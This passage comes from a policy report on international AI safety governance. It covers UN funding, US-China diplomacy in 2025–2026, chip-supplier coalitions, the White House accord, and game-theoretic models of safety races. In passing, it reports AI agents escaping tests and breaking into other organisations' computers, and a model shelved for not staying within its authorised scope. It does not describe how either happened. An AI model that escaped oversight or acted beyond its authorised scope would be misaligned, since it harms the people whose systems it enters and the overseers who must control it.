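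A fund also could not afford to pay the leading companies to slow down. The hypothetical company in the discussion of fines gained $625 million by skipping three months of safety tests. At that rate, the UN's $3 billion would cover fewer than five delays of that length.

Supporters of funding reply that safety funding shouldn't be compared with capital spending, because most of that spending goes on data centres that also serve customers, while safety research is a small field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. If each cost $300,000 a year, including equipment, the field would cost $180 million a year, and the Alignment Project's money could pay for a fifth of it for one year.

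The reply holds for data centres, but pay remains a problem. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so extra money may just raise their salaries or move them between employers. Modest sums should achieve the most when spent on people new to the subject, such as the economists and physicists the British fund attracted. Developers could still ignore what those people find, however large the grants.

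### Why Washington and Beijing might refuse

Donors can always raise more money, but it would not secure a superpower's consent. The United States hosts most of the leading AI companies and can regulate them under its own law whenever it likes. Chatham House concludes that the country has no incentive to constrain them through an international agreement. China cannot accept checks that would let outsiders see confidential model weights and training methods.

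If either Washington or Beijing refuses to accept limits on its AI research, the other is more likely to refuse too. Suppose Washington values Chinese restraint at 100 and expects to lose 60 by restraining itself. If p is the chance that China keeps its word, signing an agreement is worth 100p − 60 to Washington, so it should sign only if p is above 60 per cent. Inspectors could raise Washington's confidence, but China would keep them out. Beijing faces the same problem, since it is hard to imagine OpenAI admitting Chinese inspectors.

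Both halves of the argument are slightly overstated. American law cannot stop an accident in a Chinese laboratory, so the United States has something to gain from an agreement, though American officials have so far sought protection in a technological lead instead. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download and test. They keep their training methods and unreleased systems secret, so a scheme that counted chips would expose less than one that examined models.

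Other countries are unlikely to pressure the United States and China into cooperating on AI safety. According to Chatham House, the EU has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears American retaliation. Many developing countries care more about access to AI than about regulating it, and they depend on the United States or China for the technology. A government that needs American chips or cheap Chinese models will hesitate to join a coalition against either country.

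### The diplomatic record of 2025 and 2026

The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The next month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

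The United States attended the first session of the dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. The scientific panel presented its first report there but made no policy recommendations, because its chairs feared these would politicise the evidence. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

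Nine days after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the signatories. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) describes WAICO's aims as international cooperation and safe, fair and beneficial AI. None of the aims in these two reports would limit what a member may build.

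The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, and its founding declaration is not binding. China and the United States are therefore both willing to organise other countries around AI, but neither has asked its partners to restrain research.

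Direct talks between the United States and China have gone further than Chatham House's pessimism might suggest. In September 2026 they held a dialogue on AI, the first within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, in a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

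Six days after that speech, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before.

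After Trump and Xi met later that day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had said only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers much more, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks at the meeting and said that AI must always remain under human control.

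By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a separate November round of the AI dialogue. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Between September and November 2026, the two governments agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these commitments requires an inspection or delays a commercial model. In March 2026, Chatham House had called cooperation "near impossible", which was too strong for warnings and statements of principle, but nothing has yet disproved it for enforceable limits.

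### Could a few chip suppliers act alone?

One way to ease the problem of consent is to ask fewer governments to agree. Suppose each government has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text and decides independently of the others. The chance that all 193 UN members accept is 0.99^193, or about 14 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a group of five. Real governments bargain and follow one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly unanimity becomes unlikely as a group grows.

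Belfield's plan for conditional exports of advanced chips relies mainly on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China would not have to agree to anything in advance, but would face the terms as a buyer.

However, the United States is one of the five, and the others could not easily go ahead without it. Nvidia designs its chips in California, ASML's most advanced printing machines use light sources from San Diego, and American export law reaches many foreign products that contain American technology. A small club would therefore still need Washington's consent, though not China's. The American government was willing to impose chip controls without universal agreement, but it has not yet used them to ask for safer research.

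### The companies' offers and the White House accord

Leading companies moved faster than their governments in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced that the whole industry needed to slow down.

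On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

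The accord covers the first of Amodei's steps better than the other two. An auditor can tell a company's board that its tests are poor, but cannot assure the board that a rival will wait while the company improves them. Sceptics can also point out that the companies wrote promises they could keep without much sacrifice. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, partly because a company that paused alone might lose ground to less careful rivals. Several companies endorsed a similar sentiment in September, but given Anthropic's reversal, such statements are not a stable basis for policy.

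Still, some of the behaviour was costly. In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters. No regulator had ordered this. The decision suggests that companies will sometimes give up revenue over worries about their own product, which is easier than giving it up because a competitor's product might be dangerous.

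The change also weakens one part of the case against consent. Chatham House argues that companies have commercial reasons to resist costly rules, and that governments protect those companies. If the companies ask for rules, an American president has one less reason to refuse, though Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that he has others. Critics may also suspect the largest developers of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, so the developers' support doesn't prove that a particular rule would make research safer.

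### Money that discourages safety rules

Even if governments acquire more leverage over AI, they may use it against regulation. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order required the Commerce Department to identify American states' AI laws that it considered onerous. As far as federal law allowed, states with such laws would lose access to the money left over from a $42.45 billion broadband programme after they had paid for new connections.

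Under the order, federal agencies also had to consider similar conditions for their other discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money. In principle, a rural county could lose federal help with its internet service because its state required AI laboratories to report on safety tests.

A few months earlier, in July 2025, the Senate had rejected a related idea, voting 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have linked some federal broadband money to a pause in enforcing state AI laws. The order's legal basis was therefore weak. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but said that such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Congress attached no condition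 about AI when it approved the broadband programme in 2021, and safety tests seem to have little to do with building broadband networks.

The threat did not stop the states that mattered most from regulating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, later in December 2025, although in a weaker form than the legislature had passed. California has kept its frontier law, SB 53. Both are rich states. A poorer state still deciding whether to regulate might take the threat more seriously, and if its legislators quietly dropped a bill, there would be little evidence of it.

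Governments can put the same pressure on companies. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This attaches conditions to public money in the same way that supporters recommend, but a company that refuses to let its model help with surveillance, for example, might lose federal business because of a rule it adopted for safety or ethical reasons.

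Supporters can fairly reply that this objection is to one government's aims, and that a hostile government would have these powers whether or not anyone proposed a safety fund. But their proposals would make more AI research depend on public money and permission. An international fund with several donors would be harder for one president to redirect, though every decision would need more approvals.

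### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp use the history of other international organisations to ask whether the world needs a single body for AI. They say it would have more political weight than a collection of small bodies, and countries would not have to pay for and attend dozens of overlapping meetings. But it might be slow to set up and hard to change afterwards. Strict rules would deter countries from joining, and rules loose enough for every country to accept might achieve very little.

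The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how slow treaty-making can be. Governments negotiated it from 1973 to 1982, it took effect in 1994, and the United States has still not joined. The UN's scientific panel reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, it would double 15 to 27 times in nine years, the time the negotiations alone took. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but negotiators who began with today's systems in mind would probably finish with rules for obsolete ones.

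Leaving AI to many bodies has another weakness, which Cihon, Maas and Kemp call forum shopping. States take an issue to whichever organisation is likely to give them the answer they want. In the 1980s, rich countries moved negotiations on patents and copyright from a UN agency, where developing countries were in the majority, into trade talks, where rich countries had more bargaining power. The result was the WTO's intellectual property agreement. States now have a similar choice over AI. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within a few weeks in 2026. Joining both is sensible for a country between two blocs, but if one body later imposed strict safety conditions, its members could shift attention to the other.

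Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue that a well-designed central body could discourage forum shopping, but that a bad one, once in place, might be worse than having many bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, is also cautious about copying old ones, noting that states increasingly prefer to extend existing institutions and that American policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Even a body that only assessed the science might be premature. The review cites Roberts's argument that the UN's climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments.

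The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Cambridge defends the scattered approach. It argues that countries can coordinate without a single authority imposing the same rules on everyone, because different methods can reach equivalent results. It gives the example of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, which has more influence over AI governance than its technology would suggest because it brings American, Chinese and Indian initiatives together. Turobov and colleagues found complementary approaches among international organisations, which fits this view.

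Scattered institutions can fund research tolerably well, but they are poorly suited to withholding resources from it. Two uncoordinated funds can still support two good laboratories, and at worst they duplicate some research. A chip embargo, however, needs every major supplier to take part, because one that stays outside can sell to everyone the others refuse.

### What would show who is right

Chatham House suggests that rapid progress may become possible only when doing nothing becomes too harmful, for instance after AI failures freeze financial markets or a model plainly escapes human control. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a mild version of such an escape. The companies' appeals, the White House accord and the US-China warning channel followed within about three months, but no international limit on research did. Either the incidents were too small to test the prediction, or a crisis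 produces talks more readily than restraint. A larger accident that led only to another voluntary accord would support the second explanation.

Sceptics would have to reconsider if the American or Chinese government accepted a rule that delayed one of its own developers, or let outsiders check something it would prefer to hide. A joint count of the chips in a few large data centres would be enough, even without access to models, because it would show that the two governments could accept inspection at all. It would be nearly as important if the states that supply chips required buyers to pass safety tests, provided that American laboratories had to pass the same tests.

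The accord could produce evidence sooner. Eventually an auditor will find a serious fault in a model that a company badly wants to release. If the company waits while a competitor goes ahead, voluntary commitments are worth more than sceptics believe. The sceptics are right about the accord if the company releases the model anyway and loses neither customers nor government contracts.

Whether frontier developers adopt the methods a fund produces matters more than the size of its budget. By about 2028, the first 60 projects of Britain's Alignment Project should have produced methods that others can use. If several frontier developers have adopted some of them by then, a fund worth less than one star researcher's pay package will have changed how the largest companies work. If the methods appear only in academic journals, more money for the same kind of grant is unlikely to help.

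## Do rewards or penalties work better in a race? What the models show

Governments cannot run the same AI race twice, once with grants and once with fines, and compare the results, so researchers use simplified mathematical models of races. These models are too crude to predict what any particular company will do, but they help identify the conditions under which a reward or a penalty would work.

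### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team receives a random level of skill between 0 and µ. It then chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.7, its system has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

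The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 1, a team with no skill and no precautions can tie with the most skilled team possible, if that team takes every precaution. When µ is 10, skipping precautions rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

Teams also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

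Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its care s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

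The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives a care level above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own skill or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race with µ = 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
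| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity both generally increase the risk. But adding teams can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Only unskilled teams then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have an unskilled winner. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

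Knowledge of skill levels is dangerous because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is unskilled compensates by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses a care level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a leader that is only 0.2 ahead therefore takes an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

The model doesn't include a funder or regulator, but either could change some of its parameters. Merging teams into a joint laboratory lowers n. Sharing the winner's profits lowers e, because teams then have less to fear from losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study a commitment to share profits.

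The same formulas show how much the teams themselves would gain from an agreement. Five bitter rivals who know each other's skill have a one-in-six chance of avoiding disaster. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so each can expect 3.3 per cent of the prize. If all five were bound to complete safety, each could expect 20 per cent. They should be willing to give up a good deal to have the agreement enforced, although each would gain even more if it alone escaped enforcement.

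### A contest in which every entrant pays

Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance. Economists study who would enter by modeling the race as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor spends money but only one wins, as when several architects each prepare a design for the same building.

Suppose that a dominant AI system is worth $100 billion. A team that spends x billion dollars while its rival spends y wins with probability

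0.5 × x / (30 + x + y)

The 0.5 is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and the 30 measures the difficulty of the research. A team that wants above all to win will keep spending until its expected winnings just cover its costs, which happens when the two teams' combined spending reaches $20 billion. If it is alone in the race, it spends the whole $20 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of success. A weaker team, with a difficulty of 35 instead of 30, would break even at combined spending of $15 billion, so it stays out.

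Now suppose a government offers an intermediate prize of $20 billion for a useful system that falls short of dominance, and the team's technology gives it the same 0.5 chance of getting only that far. The team can then spend $30 billion and break even. Its chance of building the dominant system rises from 20 to 25 per cent, because work on the lesser system also advances the dominant one. If the dominant system turns out to be unsafe, the government's prize has made a disaster more likely. Developers already earn billions from products that fall short of dominance, so the market provides intermediate prizes even without government funding.

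A government could correct this with a tax that rises with the danger of the winning system. The developer of a safe system would pay nothing. If the team expected to build a fairly unsafe one and pay 20 per cent, it would spend only $10 billion, and its chance of success would fall to 12.5 per cent. If it expected to pay 40 per cent, it would not enter the race. But the tax depends on an official safety score, and the government collects it only after the system exists, which Baum thought too late for the worst outcomes. A company might also move to a country without the tax.

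Public procurement, in which a government promises to buy a product, takes effect earlier. The contract can include safety requirements, so only teams that meet them can earn the intermediate prize. The buyer can also ask rivals to work together instead of repeating one another's research. EU procurement law already provides for "innovation partnerships", in which public bodies and firms develop something new together.

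The outcome of the contest also depends heavily on what teams want. If the stronger team cared about profit instead of victory, it would spend about $4.5 billion. The weaker team could then compete, and would spend $10.5 billion if it still wanted mainly to win. Several American companies are racing in 2026, which fits this version of the model better than the one in which only the strongest team enters.

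### When unsafe development spreads

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), the race runs for many rounds. In each round, two teams choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe team pays a small cost and moves forward one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. A team that has been unsafe throughout loses everything it has gained to a disaster with probability p.

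Take s = 1.5 and p = 0.6. Suppose the prize is worth 100 for each round of a safe race. It is worth 150 a round to an unsafe winner, which finishes in two-thirds of the time. When the prize is large enough to ignore the small costs and earnings along the way, each team can expect the following per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

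Each team gets 50 if both are safe and 30 if both are unsafe, so both would prefer a safe race. But each team gets more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does.

The general conditions take two short steps. Two safe teams each get half the prize, and two unsafe teams get (1 − p) × s/2. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group if

1/2 > (1 − p) × s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s

Han and colleagues then assume that teams copy whoever is doing well. If a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, the results in each row of the table can be added up. A safe team gets half the prize from one meeting and nothing from the other. An unsafe team gets (1 − p) × s against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. Safety spreads if

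1/2 > (1 − p) × 3s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the thresholds for the risk of disaster are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, teams choose unsafe development because the extra speed is worth the risk. Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that they learn to be careful without regulation. Between the two, they would all be better off in a safe race, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and see a need for intervention only there.

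The upper part of the dilemma zone needs a milder remedy than the rest. Above p = 1 − 1/(2s) (about 0.67 here), a team that is sure its rival will be safe does better by being safe too. At p = 0.7, it would get 50 by being safe and 45 by cheating. Teams in this range are careless mainly because they fear their rivals will be, so reliable inspections might be enough without a fine.

Speeding up safe work has a limited effect. Even if research cut the speed advantage of unsafe work to 1 per cent, the dilemma zone would still run from about 0.01 to 0.67, because the faster team wins the whole prize however small its lead.

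Retaliation doesn't solve the problem either. In many repeated games, players learn to cooperate by making a cooperative first move and then copying the other player's last move. Han and colleagues found that this strategy made no difference in the race. By the time a team that starts safely can respond to an unsafe rival, it has fallen too far behind to catch up.

### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

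Han and colleagues next let safe teams punish or reward rivals for their behavior. A punishing team slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarding team speeds up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows down the team that does it.

Punishment reduces unsafe development over much of the dilemma zone, and it works best when it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little. Even wasteful punishment can work. If punishers lose as much speed as they take away, and take away enough to stop the rival, nobody finishes the race, but safe behaviour prevails throughout the dilemma zone.

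Punishment can leave every team worse off when the risk is low. At p = 0.1, two unsafe teams get 67.5 each, compared with 50 for two safe ones. If punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher, punishers still take over, and every team gets about a quarter less than it could have. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A strict rule applied to harmless uses of AI could have the same effect.

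Rewards avoid that mistake, because in their simulations fast development remained dominant when the risk was low. Within the dilemma zone, though, punishment did at least as well as rewards in most cases. Rewards did better only when giving one slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient even more. In one example, a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps and speeds up the recipient by 3. Teams that give rewards can then compete with unsafe teams once p exceeds about 0.44, whereas safe teams that give none need p above 0.78. But a reward of 3 steps makes a safe team four times as fast, which is far more than shared staff or a grant could plausibly do.

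Rewards and penalties both suffer from free riders. A safe team that accepts help but gives none moves faster than one that helps others, so rewarding teams remain rare. While they last, though, they give safe behaviour a chance to spread. Safe teams that never punish can also replace those that do, because the two behave the same until an unsafe team appears. With fewer teams left to punish it, unsafe development can then return.

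Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the wiser choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, but they favour sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. This is reasonable advice, but their rewards speed up the developers who receive them. If a funder gives a careful developer more computing power, the winner of the race may be safer but may also finish sooner, leaving less time to prepare for what it builds.

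The results also suggest that penalties on current sales do little in a close race. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a version of the model with many teams, in which customers stop using a team's products if it is found to be unsafe. With four safe teams, one unsafe team and s = 1.5, the unsafe team gets 1.5/5.5 of the market, or 27 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. A detection rate of about 27 per cent would cancel this advantage. But Han and colleagues found that adding such a penalty left their conclusions unchanged, because the final prize was so much larger than current sales. A government that expects a short race for a huge prize should therefore try to affect developers' speed, for instance through access to chips, or make unsafe developers risk losing the prize.

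### Peers and institutions

The punishments and rewards in these simulations are peer incentives, which competitors apply to one another using their own resources. A company might, for example, refuse to share research with a careless rival. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, distinguish these from institutional incentives, which come from a body with its own budget, such as the UN, the EU, the WTO or the OECD. Such a body could shut the careless rival out of a common pool of AI knowledge.

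An institution can spread the cost among its members, which makes free riding less of a problem. It can also see how many developers are complying and adjust its methods. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts suggest adapting a policy called "first carrot, then stick", which starts with rewards and switches to punishment once enough participants cooperate. Suppose a fund has $90 million a year for ten developers. If only one is careful, the fund can give it the whole $90 million, whereas punishing the other nine would leave $10 million for each. Once nine are careful, the fund can spend the whole sum on punishing the last one.

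In general studies of cooperation, this policy worked better than rewards or punishments alone. It may work less well for AI, because developers that expect the rewards to end might rush to finish first. The same research agenda warns that institutions are expensive to set up, and that in climate games local ones have done better than a single global authority.

Another way to limit over-regulation is to penalise only teams that break a voluntary commitment. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares this with sanctions on all unsafe teams. Both reduce unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but only the broader sanctions slow teams down when the risk is low and speed is useful. A government could apply this to the White House accord by penalising companies that break it. Companies might then refuse to sign, so those that stay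 out would also have to lose something, such as access to shared computing power.

### Newer work on subsidies and standards

Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms includes safety knowledge that grows at its own pace, which the earlier race models lack. There is no danger as long as AI systems are no more capable than this knowledge can handle. Once a firm passes that point, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and can see what the other does.

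Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety knowledge grows half as fast as the firms could advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms are better off pacing themselves if the yearly risk from racing is above (1 − 0.5) × 20, or 10 per cent. If public grants made safety knowledge grow three-quarters as fast as the firms could advance, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. An incentive fund could make restraint more attractive without paying any developer to slow down.

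But both firms may prefer restraint and still race. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing can persist even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms could, because each firm may race if it expects the other to. They also found that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's moves. Real developers respond to each other constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether companies should disclose what their unreleased models can do.

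Different causes of haste need different remedies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the gain from beating rivals. Making developers pay for harm addresses the danger to others, and sharing the prize reduces the gain from winning, but neither does much about impatience. The paper also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others (2026) in which dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. This agrees with most of Armstrong and colleagues' results on the number of competitors.

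Subsidies for computing power can increase or reduce safety. In a 2023 model by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, raising the price of compute makes evenly matched developers safer only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. Otherwise, cheaper compute is better for safety. A government that wants to tax or subsidise chips therefore needs to know how developers would use them.

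A safety standard placed on the wrong company can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose the two would bring the product to a safety score of 7 without regulation. If the law requires the second company to reach 5, the first may do less and leave the second to meet the standard, so the product ends up at 5. A stricter rule that applies to the right company can help both, because each can then rely on the other to do its share.

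*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines competition among businesses that buy access to an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads its developer to invest more in safety. The main analysis assumes a single developer, however, so it offers little evidence about a race between several.

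### What the results depend on

The peer punishments in Han and colleagues' model work because each team can see whether its rival was unsafe in the last round. If an unsafe team moves 1.5 steps per round (s = 1.5), a punisher must take away half a step per round to cancel the advantage. If the punisher notices only a quarter of unsafe rounds, it must take away two steps each time, which is more than the unsafe team moves in a round. Mistaken punishments would also slow down careful teams. Whether anyone can observe safety well enough is a separate problem from whether punishment works.

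The advice also depends on the level of risk, which nobody knows for frontier AI. With s = 1.5, effective punishment is harmful at p = 0.2 and helpful at p = 0.5, and experts' estimates of the risk could easily differ by that much.

People may not respond to risk as the equations predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which unsafe development also moved 1.5 steps instead of one, and carried a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. On Han and colleagues' thresholds, 60 per cent lies inside the dilemma zone and 90 per cent above it, yet participants were about equally careless at both levels. The comparison is rough because the risk grew with each unsafe choice, so people who mixed safe and unsafe choices faced less than the maximum. The opponent's previous move had a clearer effect, with an unsafe move almost doubling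 the odds of an unsafe reply, other things being equal. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that seeing a rival act safely may encourage safe development more than a larger threat would.

AI systems are a poor substitute for people in such tests. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people. In the game, an unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more per round whatever the opponent does. A guaranteed fine above 1.4 points would remove that immediate gain, but the unsafe player would still be half a step closer to the final prize.

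Han and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk, which makes over-regulation look more common than it is. At p = 0.1, two unsafe teams together earn 35 more a round than two safe ones. If a disaster also did the public harm equal to h times the value of the prize, the expected public harm would be 0.1 × 150 × h a round, which exceeds 35 when h is above about 2.3. An accident with a very powerful system could easily do more harm than that.

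Most of these races also have a finish line and a large advantage for whoever crosses it first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may have neither. It may be a permanent effort to stay ahead, and companies that come later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If a lead is worth less, a company has less reason to neglect safety, and a moderate fine might be enough to deter it.

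Finally, someone has to pay for the rewards and penalties. Few companies would slow their own research to punish a rival, and competition law might forbid them from doing so together. A public body would need a budget that is large enough to matter compared with what the winner of the race stands to gain. In the all-pay contest, a $20 billion prize raised the chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent, but a $3 billion prize, equal to the target for the UN's fund, would raise it only to about 21 per cent.

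## Can research money change what scientists work on?

A scientist who has spent ten years on one subject cannot switch as easily as the developers in models of a race, who change course as soon as it benefits them. Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to get scientists to switch. Most of the good evidence comes from biology and from the collapse of Soviet science, and very little comes from AI.

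### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies how American biomedical researchers respond to money for particular subjects. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues targeted calls, each offering roughly $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. A scientist can respond to one of these calls, apply for an ordinary grant or do neither.

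Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, giving a high score to documents that share rare terms. He then looked at who applied. The data cover about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about one in 1,800. If scientists often enter calls that resemble their past work, and larger budgets do little to attract others, changing subject must be difficult for them. By comparing how similarity and budget each affected applications, Myers could estimate how much extra money would make up for a given change of direction.

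Myers found that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation, which he considers a small change, requires a fourfold increase in the funding the scientist can expect. An online appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her easiest next project might be a dengue vaccine, also in monkeys. A DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV is one standard deviation further away. She would still be testing vaccines in monkeys, but she would want about four times the money to choose that project over the dengue vaccine.

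The 2018 version of the paper estimated that it would take an extra $1 million a year to get a scientist to change what they work on, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) explains that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to make a larger change, of 30 per cent. None of the NIH's common grants pays that much.

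Whether scientists applied for funding depended much more on how well a call fit their past work than on the size of its budget. In one version of the analysis, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000, while a budget one standard deviation larger raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being among the 1 per cent of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

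Myers also tested whether winning changed scientists' research. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

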